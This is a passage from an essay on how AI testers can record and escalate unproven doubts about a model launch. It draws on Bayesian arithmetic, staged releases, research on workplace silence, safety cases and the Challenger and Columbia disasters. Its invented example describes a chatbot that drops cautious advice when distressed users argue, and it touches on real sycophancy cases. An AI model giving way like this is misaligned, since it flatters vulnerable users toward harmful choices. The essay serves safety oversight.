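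Colleagues who talk to each other do not judge independently. Suppose a second tester hears about the first flag, goes along with it half the time, and otherwise judges for herself. Of the models her colleague had flagged, she would flag 70 per cent of the defective ones and 54 per cent of the sound ones. Because she would often agree in either case, her flag raises the chance of a defect only from 9 to about 12 per cent. If she always went along, it would stay at 9 per cent.

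Testers can also make the same mistake without speaking to each other. Two people who try similar prompts may both dislike a harmless new tone. Their flags would be more informative if they had different backgrounds, tested different kinds of use, and wrote down their judgements before hearing each other's. In Klein's "premortem" method, team members also write before they hear from each other. They imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then the facilitator collects reasons from everyone, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein recommend the method because people tend to suppress their doubts as an organisation commits to a plan.

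The number of testers who raise no concern also matters. If ten equally skilled, independent testers examine the same aspects of a model and only one raises a concern, the chance of a defect falls to about 0.2 per cent, because several of them would probably have noticed a real defect. If three of the ten raise a concern, the chance is about 11 per cent. But this reasoning fails if the testers looked at different things. If a virologist is the only one of the ten who asked about viruses, the other nine testers' silence is almost no evidence against her concern.

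### When a delay is worth its cost

A company doesn't need to believe that a model is defective before it delays a launch. It can compare the harm that a delay would probably prevent with what the delay would cost. Delay is worthwhile if

$$p\times r\times L>C$$

Here *p* is the chance of a defect, *L* is the loss if a defective model goes out, *r* is the share of that loss that a delay would avert, and *C* is the cost of the delay. Suppose the loss would be 20 times the cost of the delay and a delay would avert all of it (*r* = 1). The company should then delay if the chance of a defect is above 5 per cent. A single flag raises the chance from 2 per cent, at which the company could launch, to 9 per cent, which is enough to justify waiting.

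Under this rule, the tester and the company need rough estimates of four quantities, rather than proof that the model is defective or safe. A disagreement about any of the four can explain why they disagree about the launch.

It is easy to overestimate how much of the loss a delay would avert. Two weeks of waiting won't help if nobody uses them to look for the fault. If a delay would avert only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent, and one flag is no longer enough. A tester who asks for more time therefore has a stronger case if she can say what she would do with it.

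The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. The company itself bears much of the cost of a delay, through lost sales or a lead for a competitor, but many of the losses from a defective model fall on users and other people. If the company counted only a quarter of those losses, its threshold would rise from 5 to 20 per cent, and it would launch despite the flag. A delay also harms users, however, if the new version is more useful or fixes a fault in the old one.

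At some stakes, a tester's unease can't change the decision. If the possible loss from launching were 10,000 times the loss from a delay, the threshold would be 0.01 per cent, and the original 2 per cent chance would already be far too high. The company would need much stronger evidence of safety whether or not anyone felt uneasy. If the possible loss were only five times the loss from a delay, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and one flag wouldn't justify a delay by itself. In this example, a single flag changes the decision only when the threshold is between 2 and 9 per cent.

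### Tests, staged releases and rollback

The company could run a targeted test for the suspected fault before deciding whether to launch or delay. Suppose the test catches 80 per cent of defective models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound ones. If a model that one tester has flagged fails, the chance that it is defective rises from 9 to about 45 per cent. If it passes, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, roughly where it was before the tester raised her concern. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the company would delay after a fail and launch after a pass.

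If the test caught only 20 per cent of defective models, with the same rate of false alarms, the chance of a defect after a pass would still be about 8 per cent. The tester should therefore help design the test, because she has the best idea of where the fault might be. It would also help to agree in advance what counts as a fail, so that neither side can reinterpret the result later.

In a staged release, the company gives the new model to a small share of users before everyone else. Their ordinary use can reveal faults that tests miss. In the earlier example, a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and there are a million conversations a day. A release to 1 per cent of users would produce the fault about seven times in a week. If the company's monitoring recognised one case in ten, it would have about an even chance of noticing the fault that week. The usefulness of a staged release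 therefore depends on what the company looks for, as OpenAI's A/B tests of the April 2025 update showed.

The company can also launch the model to everyone, monitor it, and withdraw it if the suspected fault appears too often. For example, it might restore the old version if more than 2 per cent of a daily sample of conversations showed the fault. The company should set this figure before the launch, because afterwards some users will like the new model, the people who approved it will have a reason to defend it, and the tester may have to argue her case again.

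The table compares the expected cost of each response for the model with the 9 per cent chance of a defect, counting the cost of a delay as 1. We again assume that the loss is 20 times the cost of a delay. We also assume that a staged release exposes 5 per cent of users, that a rollback trigger catches 70 per cent of defects, and that after a full launch a quarter of the harm happens before the rollback. The table leaves out the cost of tests, monitoring and mistaken rollbacks.

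| Response to the flag | Expected cost | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to everyone at once | 1.85 | The possible harm is large |
| Delay | 1.00 | Nobody uses the time to look for the fault |
| Launch to everyone, with monitoring and a preset rollback trigger | 0.88 | Harm happens quickly |
| Staged release with the same trigger | 0.62 | A few users could do great harm |
| Targeted test, then delay after a fail or launch to everyone after a pass | 0.54 | Nobody knows what to test for |
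| Targeted test, then delay after a fail or a staged release after a pass | 0.29 | The test and the monitoring share a blind spot |

The targeted test does well because most flagged models are sound and the test lets most of those go ahead. Different assumptions would change the figures, but this reason doesn't depend on their exact values. In this example, testing is better than delaying immediately as long as the loss from the test is less than about 0.46 of the loss from the delay. A two-day test would easily qualify if the alternative were a two-week delay.

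Delay is the better response when the harm would be severe and a rollback couldn't undo it. If a new chatbot has given someone instructions for a weapon, restoring the old one won't take them back. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. A staged release offers little protection in these cases, because even in a small group one user may be enough to cause the harm. Delay may also be necessary when the concern is still too vague to test, but the company should use the time to question the tester about particular conversations, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses.

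Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a similarly graded response in medicine. They think a bad gut feeling about a child should always lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They don't want inexperienced doctors to send every such child to hospital, since this could cause many unnecessary visits.

### False alarms and strategic objections

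One objection is that a company that took every doubt seriously might never launch anything, because many sound models would make at least one tester uneasy. The worked example supports part of this objection. If ten independent testers each flag 8 per cent of sound models, 57 per cent of sound models will be flagged by at least one tester, and a rule that let any tester stop a launch would delay all of those.

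The objection is much weaker if a flag leads to a test. Suppose that every flag prompts its own targeted test, each test has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, and the company delays a launch only if the model fails a test. The company would then delay about 8 per cent of sound models and run fewer than one extra test per sound model on average. These figures assume that the tests are affordable and that their errors are independent. A company with a hundred testers would need to be more selective about which flags to test.

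Hospitals have faced the same problem. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* notes that nurses have trouble justifying a concern when neither the vital signs nor a prediction model has reached its threshold. Many hospitals therefore let staff ask for help because they are worried, even if other signs look normal (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025, *When Nurses Worry*). Those who answer can still decide how urgent the call is. In the study of nurses' worry scores, nurses contacted a clinician in 93 per cent of cases when their worry rose to 2, but the clinician came to the bedside in only 29 per cent.

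England has extended this approach to patients and their families through Martha's Rule, named after a 13-year-old girl who died of sepsis in 2021 after her parents' concerns went unheeded. The rule lets patients, relatives and staff call a dedicated number to ask for an urgent review. Hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026). About a third concerned a patient who was getting acutely worse. Of all the calls, 4 per cent led to a transfer to more specialised or intensive care, and another 14 per cent led to some other change in treatment.

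The number of calls has been manageable so far. With more than 200 hospital sites taking part by early 2026, the total is a few calls per site each month. Seven hospital trusts also tried the rule in their emergency departments and received 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026. They needed no extra clinical staff, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es*.

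Luck, in *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule*, reports that 61 per cent of the 1,781 staff calls to Martha's Rule helplines in the first 18 months helped to identify a patient who was deteriorating, compared with about a third of all calls. Some patients would have received the same treatment without a call, so these figures don't show how much difference the calls made. A fuller national evaluation is still to come, according to NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026).

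Martha's Rule is also an easier case than an AI launch. A call brings a clinician to one bed while the rest of the hospital keeps working, and few callers have anything to gain from a false alarm. An AI tester might object to a launch because she dislikes the company's strategy or wants more resources for her team. Or she might think nobody should build such models, in which case she may sincerely believe this one is dangerous but would probably object to the next one too.

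An objection from someone who objects to nearly everything is weak evidence of a defect. If a tester flags 90 per cent of defective models and 80 per cent of sound ones, her flag raises a 2 per cent chance of a defect to only 2.2 per cent. The company can learn these rates only if it records her forecasts and how they turned out. It should still be slow to dismiss a specific claim because of who made it. If she says the model will help a user hide a crime, the company can test that claim whatever her motives.

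Testers may also stay silent for strategic reasons. A tester may own shares in the company, or fear that colleagues will blame her for a delay that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose testers keep half of their doubts to themselves, whether the model is sound or not. Each would then flag 20 per cent of defective models instead of 40, and 4 per cent of sound ones instead of 8. A flag would be just as strong evidence of a defect as before, so the company would see no drop in the quality of its warnings, even though each tester gave half as many.

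## How to write the concern down

Launch reviewers can weigh only the doubts they hear about, and many go unreported. Some testers keep quiet for strategic reasons, but research on silence at work suggests that most people do so for simpler ones.

### Why doubts go unwritten

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four (85 per cent) said they had at least once felt unable to raise something important with their bosses, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. The interviewees came from part-time MBA classes at one university, so the 85 per cent may not hold for other workers.

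The most common fear, which 30 per cent mentioned, was being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Some 27.5 per cent feared damaging relationships they relied on, 25 per cent thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5 per cent feared punishment, such as losing a promotion. Many gave more than one reason. A promise not to punish anyone therefore removes only part of the problem, even if staff believe it.

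The fear of punishment has some basis. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that whistleblowing harmed people's careers in 43 to 57 per cent of the cases it covers. But those cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and adding a note to a review document is much less drastic than whistleblowing.

Interviewees found some subjects especially hard to raise. More than a third had kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or boss, and about as many about problems with how the organisation worked. A tester who thinks the safety tests missed something may be criticising both. One man at a non-profit said he and his colleagues usually didn't tell project directors about gaps in the research. Some people who couldn't discuss general problems could still talk about a specific task, which is a reason to write about a particular test rather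 than the quality of testing as a whole.

About three-quarters of those who had kept quiet thought colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it. So a manager who hears no concerns from a team can't conclude that nobody has noticed a problem.

An evaluator with no failing result also faces the beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied these beliefs in *Implicit Voice Theories*. They began with interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to see whether the same beliefs were more widespread, and then developed questionnaires to measure five of them. Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that there were more than 230 interviews, with staff from all levels of a multinational technology company. These employees held back ideas for improvements as well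 as bad news.

One of the five beliefs is that people need solid data or a solution before they speak. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues reproduce some of the statements used to measure this belief. One is that presenting "underdeveloped, under-researched ideas to your group is never a good idea". Another is that people who speak up must be able to answer every question to look good. An unproven concern cannot meet either standard.

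People who hold such beliefs may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". A tester may think of her silence as professional good manners or scientific caution.

Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 67 organisations. Those who held the five beliefs more strongly also reported more silence, whether from fear or from resignation, even after the researchers adjusted for how open the managers seemed. But the researchers combined the five beliefs into one score, so the result doesn't show how much the belief that people need solid data contributes. The survey also can't show that the beliefs cause the silence. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, also found that the beliefs helped explain silence in four organisations.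 In a separate study with invented scenarios, the beliefs did not predict who would speak up, but Glassenberg concluded that this study had measured helping rather than speaking up.

The two also disagree about whether teams share these beliefs. Knoll and colleagues found that about a fifth of the variation lay between teams, while Glassenberg found no clustering by team. A test lead may be able to change what her team thinks is worth reporting if Knoll and colleagues are right, but she may have to ask each person separately if Glassenberg is right.

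There is less evidence from AI companies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that AI workers in one study kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of harming their reputations. This fits what Milliken and colleagues found, although "AI workers" can include people who don't test frontier models. *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, quotes a respondent to its anonymous survey of AI insiders who expects official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't say how many people answered, and it campaigns for better reporting systems, so the quotation shows only that some staff think this way. In another survey, open to staff at six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, AIWI tries to screen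 out impostors with questions that only an insider could answer.

AI staff share their worries with each other. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that researchers at several companies discussed his comments in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners, and that some were also urging top executives to pause development. These conversations were mostly about the speed of AI development rather than a particular launch. But doubts about a launch can easily stay in the same chats, where nobody has to answer them.

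### The same concern, written twice

In this invented example, a tester spends three days talking to a new version of a chatbot. She plays upset users who want to do something rash, such as stop taking prescribed medicine. The model has passed every safety test, but after 40 conversations she thinks it gives in too easily when a distressed user argues with it.

In her first note, she writes, "The new model is too soft with people who are upset. I'm not comfortable with this going out." This is honest, and it describes the problem more clearly than "slightly off", the phrase OpenAI's testers used about GPT-4o. But a reviewer could reply that the company wanted a warmer model, and neither would know how to settle the disagreement.

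The table shows the record she writes with help from the head of behaviour testing. It also includes the disposition and the date for looking back, which are added later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the evaluator observed | In 40 conversations on 1–3 May, the new model first advised caution every time. In 14 it dropped that advice and supported the user's plan after the user objected, 11 times after a single objection. The current public version did this in 2 of 20 conversations. Transcripts and settings are in the test folder. |
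| What she infers | The new model probably gives up sound advice more readily when a user is distressed. It may instead give way to anyone who argues. |
| Harm she fears | Someone in a crisis takes a dangerous step with the model's encouragement. |
| Confidence | 70 per cent that the new model gives way in at least 20 per cent of the distressed conversations in the test below. Chance of serious harm to at least one user within three months: a guess, somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent. |
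| What nobody tested | Calm users, voice, languages other than English, and conversations longer than 15 messages. One person played every user and knew which model she was talking to. |
| What would confirm or remove the concern | Other people write 200 scripts, each with a distressed and a calm version, and run them on both models. Graders don't know which model they are grading. If the new model gives way in 20 per cent or more of the distressed conversations, the concern stands. Below 10 per cent, she withdraws it. In between, the release starts with a small share of users. |
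| Action she requests | Run this test before the launch. If there isn't time, release the model to 5 per cent of users first. |
| Deadline | A reply by 6 May and results by 11 May. The launch review meets on 12 May. |
| Owner | Ruth Haldane, head of behaviour testing |
| Disposition | 12 May, launch review: the new model gave way in 34 of 200 distressed conversations (17 per cent) and the public version in 18 (9 per cent). Release to 5 per cent of users, with weekly checks of a sample of conversations, because the result fell between the two limits. The evaluator would have preferred to fix the fault first. |
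| Date for looking back | 12 August |

### What each field is for

The record separates what she observed from what she infers because reviewers may accept one and reject the other. Haldane can agree that the model gave way 14 times and still think distress had nothing to do with it. The total matters as much as the 14, since 14 cases out of 40 are much more worrying than 14 out of 4,000. The comparison with the public version also helps, because if the two versions were equally firm, chance alone would make the new model do this much worse about 4 per cent of the time.

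These numbers still aren't a failing result, because nobody had set a standard in advance and the tester steered each conversation herself. She may have pushed harder on the new model because she already suspected it. Her 40 conversations do give good grounds for running a test.

The evaluator names the harm so that nobody mistakes her concern for a matter of taste. Reviewers who read only that the model is "too soft" may think she means its tone, but if they read that someone might stop taking medicine, they can ask how bad the outcome would be and whether a rollback could undo it.

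She has some basis for the 70 per cent, because she has just spent three days watching how the model behaves. She knows much less about what distressed people do after talking to a chatbot, so she gives a wide range for the chance of harm. A single figure for "how worried I am" would hide this difference in how much she knows.

The list of things nobody tested keeps readers from overestimating what her conversations show. It should also include what the company's own tests left out. In this example, the safety tests sent the model single messages from people in distress and never had a user argue back, so the model's perfect score was little evidence for or against her concern.

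The limits that she and Haldane set in advance determine how large the test must be. If the true rate were 20 per cent, a test of 40 conversations would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, too wide to tell 10 per cent from 20. With 200 conversations, the margin would be between 5 and 6 points. Even then, a result of 34 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 23 per cent, so this test didn't rule out the rate she feared. The record therefore needs a plan for results that fall between the limits.

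Some evaluators can't think of any result that would change their minds. They may object to launching any model of this kind, or the behaviour they fear may be too rare for a test of reasonable size to find. They should write down which reason applies, because each needs a different reply.

A request should be something the owner can grant. Haldane can approve a test that takes a few days, but she can't act on "Take this more seriously." The deadline has to leave time to act before the launch review meets. If there is no reply by 6 May, the tester can escalate by sending the same record to Haldane's superior, without having to argue about whether anyone was supposed to answer.

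The owner should be a person rather than a team, because when ten people know about a problem, each can assume that another will deal with it. Milliken and colleagues' finding that silence is often collective seems to support this.

The disposition matters most to people who think speaking up is futile. *Safety listening*, a thesis on how people respond to safety warnings, points out that a warning may achieve nothing if listeners ignore or dismiss it. A company can't promise to agree with every concern, but it can promise a decision, a reason and the name of whoever decided, rather than just "Noted". The evaluator should be able to add whether she accepts the answer, as this tester did, so that nobody later mistakes her silence for agreement.

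On the review date, the owner compares the record with what happened in real use. She should do this for every concern, including those that proved unfounded, so that the company can work out how often its testers raise false alarms.

### Scoring the forecast

The tester's 70 per cent is a forecast with resolution criteria, a rule agreed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. The company can therefore score it. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

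$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

The tester gave a probability of 0.7 that the rate would be at least 20 per cent. It was 17 per cent, so the event didn't happen, and her score is (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. A colleague who said 0.2 would have scored 0.04. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 each time.

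Her score was poor because she was too confident that the new model would cross the 20 per cent limit. The new model did give way nearly twice as often as the public version. If she had also given a probability of 0.9 that it would give way more often, that forecast would have scored 0.01. It's better to make several forecasts about one concern, because a tester can be right that there is a fault but wrong about its size.

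The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose a tester really believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *f*. Her expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

She can't change the last term, so she does best by setting *f* equal to *p*. If she believes 0.7 but writes 0.95 to get attention, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to about 0.27.

The same rule makes it acceptable to report an unlikely danger. An evaluator who gives a fault a 5 per cent chance scores 0.0025 if it never appears. Nobody can say she was wrong, and if the possible harm is great, 5 per cent may be reason enough to run a test. This partly answers the belief that people need solid data before they speak, because she only has to state how likely the fault is, not show that it exists.

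Scores can mislead when the event is rare. If 2 per cent of models have a serious defect, a tester who says "2 per cent" about every model will average about 0.02, which looks excellent even though she has never picked out a bad one. The company should compare each tester with that baseline. It also needs many forecasts. If one tester always says 0.7 about events that happen 70 per cent of the time, and another always says 0.5, it would take roughly 80 forecasts to be reasonably sure that the first was better. Few testers will make 80 forecasts about launches, but they could reach that number by forecasting individual test results.

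Another advantage of forecasts about test results is that the company can check them even if it delays the launch. But it should be wary of tying pay to forecasting scores, since testers could improve their averages by choosing easy questions.

### Attaching the doubt to a claim

A forecast helps when someone can run a test. Evaluators can also record a doubt by attaching it to the argument that the model is safe. In some industries, companies write a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a certain use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this model is safe to release", and breaks it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence.

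The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking such arguments. They call a stated reason to doubt part of the argument a defeater. The people responsible for the safety case have to record each defeater where it applies and deal with it. They also look for defeaters themselves, partly to guard against confirmation bias, since people trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is.

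An evaluator can challenge a claim by offering evidence that it is false, by questioning the quality of the evidence behind it, or by accepting that evidence and arguing that it doesn't support the claim. The last approach suits an unproven concern particularly well. In the invented example, the safety case might include the claim that the model responds safely to people in distress, with its perfect score on 1,200 single messages as evidence. The tester's defeater would be "No user argues back in any of these messages." She can establish this by reading the test, without showing that the model fails.

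If she reports only that she thinks the model has a fault, reviewers may ask her for proof, but once she has shown that the evidence doesn't cover the claim, the people making the claim have to respond. They can gather new evidence, as Haldane did with the 200 scripts. They can narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, although they may then have to restrict the release. Or they can accept the doubt and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby allow doubts to remain as long as no known, unresolved doubt would change the decision.

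In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model was not capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence in the argument, but trying to do so helped improve the safety case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. METR reasoned similarly, without this formal structure, when it accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report but questioned the alignment assessment behind it.

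A critic can always think of another doubt, and no company can test every language, mood and length of conversation. The method doesn't solve this problem, so someone still has to judge which defeaters deserve work. A good defeater includes a reason the gap might matter. "Nobody tested Icelandic" is weak by itself, but much stronger if the model has already behaved differently in other languages with few speakers.

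The method also works only on a written argument. If a company has just a list of test scores, an evaluator can direct her doubt at the launch decision by writing, "We are treating these scores as evidence that the model is safe for people in distress, and they don't show that." Someone then has to defend launching on the basis of those scores.

### When a lawyer reads the record

Other people may read these records years later. In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, if the demand is proportionate to the case. Government investigators can also subpoena documents, as 42 state attorneys general did in 2026 when they sought OpenAI's records on sycophancy. If a tester warns in writing about distressed users and someone is injured after the launch, the record could help a plaintiff argue that the company knew of the danger.

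Companies that want their testers to write less for this reason would get less protection than they might hope, because discovery also covers chat messages and emails, and lawyers can question employees under oath. OpenAI employees have already described to reporters a Slack channel where staff discussed GPT-4o's sycophancy. If a company avoids formal records, its opponents may still find the warning but no evidence that the company responded to it. A record that includes a test result and the reasons for the company's decision can help it show that it took reasonable care.

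Some records will still hurt a company that acted sensibly, because a warning looks much clearer after someone has been injured. A complete archive offers some protection. If the company can show that it investigated 30 similar concerns and found nothing wrong in 28, a jury can better understand why it didn't treat the next one as an emergency. But a company that mainly wants to minimise its legal exposure may prefer fewer records, which can conflict with the safety of its users. No way of writing the record will fully remove that conflict.

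Evaluators should write plainly, separate facts from guesses, leave out details that identify real users, and avoid legal verdicts. A tester can usefully report that "the model gave way in 14 of 40 conversations", but should avoid writing "we are being criminally negligent", which is a legal conclusion the tester probably isn't qualified to draw. Copying a lawyer into the message doesn't automatically make it confidential. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, but the underlying facts remain open to discovery. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must also preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise it for destroying them.

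The evaluator should assume that the record isn't private. Whether the law protects her from retaliation for writing it is a separate question.

### Forms that put people off

A form with eleven fields can discourage people from reporting a concern. Detert and Edmondson describe the belief that a person needs solid data before speaking up, and a box marked "evidence" would make that belief company procedure. A tester who already holds it may wait until she can fill the box, and by then the model may have launched.

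The company can avoid this by asking for very little in the first entry, perhaps only what the tester noticed and where someone else could look. "It feels slightly off when I'm upset, see these three conversations" would be enough. The owner would then have two days to complete the record with her, and "don't know" would be an acceptable answer in every field. The vague first note in the example is therefore a problem only if nobody follows it up.

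Writing to the owner may also be easier than speaking in a meeting. Two other beliefs Detert and Edmondson identified are that people shouldn't embarrass their boss in public and shouldn't bypass their boss. An evaluator who sends a record to her test lead does neither. Those beliefs will still make it harder for her to escalate if the lead ignores her, which is one reason to agree on the next person to contact before any dispute begins.

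A form may not do much to get people to record their concerns. According to *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, efforts to encourage people to speak up in hospitals have had disappointing results, partly because it was unclear what they were meant to achieve. How colleagues treat each other probably matters more. Enno Siemsen and colleagues studied American companies and found, according to HR Magazine, that people with little confidence in their knowledge were more willing to share it where they felt safe doing so. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless was a key reason people stayed silent. Seeing a colleague's half-formed doubt lead to a real test gives a tester some evidence that she isn't powerless.

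### Numbers that look too exact

A probability based on judgement can be mistaken for a measurement. The tester's 70 per cent was her judgement after 40 conversations, but a slide for senior managers might show it beside a measured failure rate of 17 per cent as if the two were the same kind of number. Anyone who copies her figure should also state what it is based on.

Leaving numbers out doesn't solve the problem. If the tester writes that the fault is "quite likely", one reviewer may think of 30 per cent and another of 80, without noticing the misunderstanding. Small errors in the number do little harm by comparison. By the formula above, a tester who writes 0.7 when 0.75 would have been more accurate worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0025. She can round to the nearest 10 per cent, except for small chances, where the difference between 1 and 5 per cent can determine whether a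 launch goes ahead.

When the evidence is thin, giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, and the range can still guide a decision. In the last section's example, a delay was worthwhile if the chance of a defect was above 5 per cent. This tester put the chance of serious harm somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent. If the company used the same 5 per cent threshold for that harm, it could justify either launching or waiting, depending on which end of the range it chose. Treating the midpoint, 10.5 per cent, as the answer would be a mistake. Her range is a reason to run the test, which takes only a few days and may show whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

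## How other fields escalate technical dissent

A clear record of a concern achieves little if the person who receives it can ignore it. NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, have formal procedures for staff who disagree with a technical decision. NASA developed its current procedure after losing two space shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. Before each loss, engineers had worried about the fault that destroyed the shuttle but could not prove it would do so.

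### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings in a joint of one of the solid rocket boosters, so they failed to seal it and hot gas escaped. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, questioned the people who had argued about the launch the evening before.

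NASA normally required those who wanted to fly to show they were ready. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and several levels of managers reviewed the certificates. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, signed its certificate on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings, although hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch pad might fall to 18°F (−8°C). No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). That evening they explained their worries by telephone to managers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA in charge of the boosters. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

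The engineers had little evidence. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, hot gas had leaked past some of the O-rings and blackened the grease. Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected the recovered boosters, thought that cold made the rings harder and slower to seal. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rings spring back. Someone else noted that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he had no other evidence to present.

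George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, though he would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went on arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour of it. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

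Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that, in a colleague's summary of the meeting, it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Lund also said that Marshall had always made him defend Thiokol's readiness to fly, but that night he found himself trying to prove that the booster would fail. He realised only days later that the roles had "kind of switched".

Nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them did not fail even on the day of the accident.

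The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose one organisation stops a launch only if it is 95 per cent sure of a disaster, and another launches only if it is 99 per cent sure of safety. An engineer whose evidence puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent would stop the launch at the second organisation but not at the first. The two would reach different decisions whenever the chance of disaster was between 1 and 95 per cent.

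The engineers' objection also went no further than Marshall. In a call earlier that day, Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle project, had heard Thiokol recommend a delay, and he suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only questions that needed study, and he testified that he himself decided not to tell Aldrich. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that William Lucas, the head of Marshall, said the "reporting chain" had not required him to pass on the concerns. The officials who approved the launch therefore didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

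### Vaughan's objection to the simple story

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the managers followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Over several years, engineers and managers at both NASA and Thiokol had come to accept O-ring damage as normal because the joints had always held. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her book, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*), disputed the common view that managers had given in to pressure and overruled engineers who knew better.

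In Vaughan's account, the engineers' case looked weak by standards everyone on the call shared. NASA's engineers expected numbers and routinely attacked each other's data. Thiokol was suddenly challenging a position it had defended for years, and the warm flight seemed to contradict its argument. Some testimony supports Vaughan. One chart Boisjoly showed that night was unchanged from an earlier presentation and included the reasons for continuing to fly. The Los Angeles Times reported that NASA officials told the commission they had rejected the engineers' first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together".

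Vaughan's account is compatible with Lund's. Marshall may always have demanded strong data, but until then Thiokol had used data to show that it was ready to fly. When Thiokol recommended waiting and Marshall held that recommendation to the same standard, any gap in the data counted in favor of launching.

If Vaughan is right, honest managers who follow their own rules can make this mistake. A better reporting channel might not have saved Challenger, because Aldrich could have judged the data by the same standard as Reinartz. An AI company faces a similar danger if several models have shown the same odd behaviour without causing obvious harm. Its testers may stop reporting the behaviour, and the next one to object will have to explain why it matters now.

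### Columbia and the missing images

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. They wanted the Department of Defense to photograph the shuttle in orbit. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for such images, none of which managers pursued. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts.

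The board found that the burden of proof had reversed again. Engineers needed images to find out whether the damage was serious, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would request images. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an angry email about the refusal but didn't send it because he did not want to bypass his managers.

These engineers asked for a test, which would have cost far less than cancelling a flight. The test might not have saved the crew, although the board thought another shuttle might have been able to rescue them. AI testers can face the same problem if their company pays for a new test only after the model has failed an existing one.

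### Three procedures for dissent

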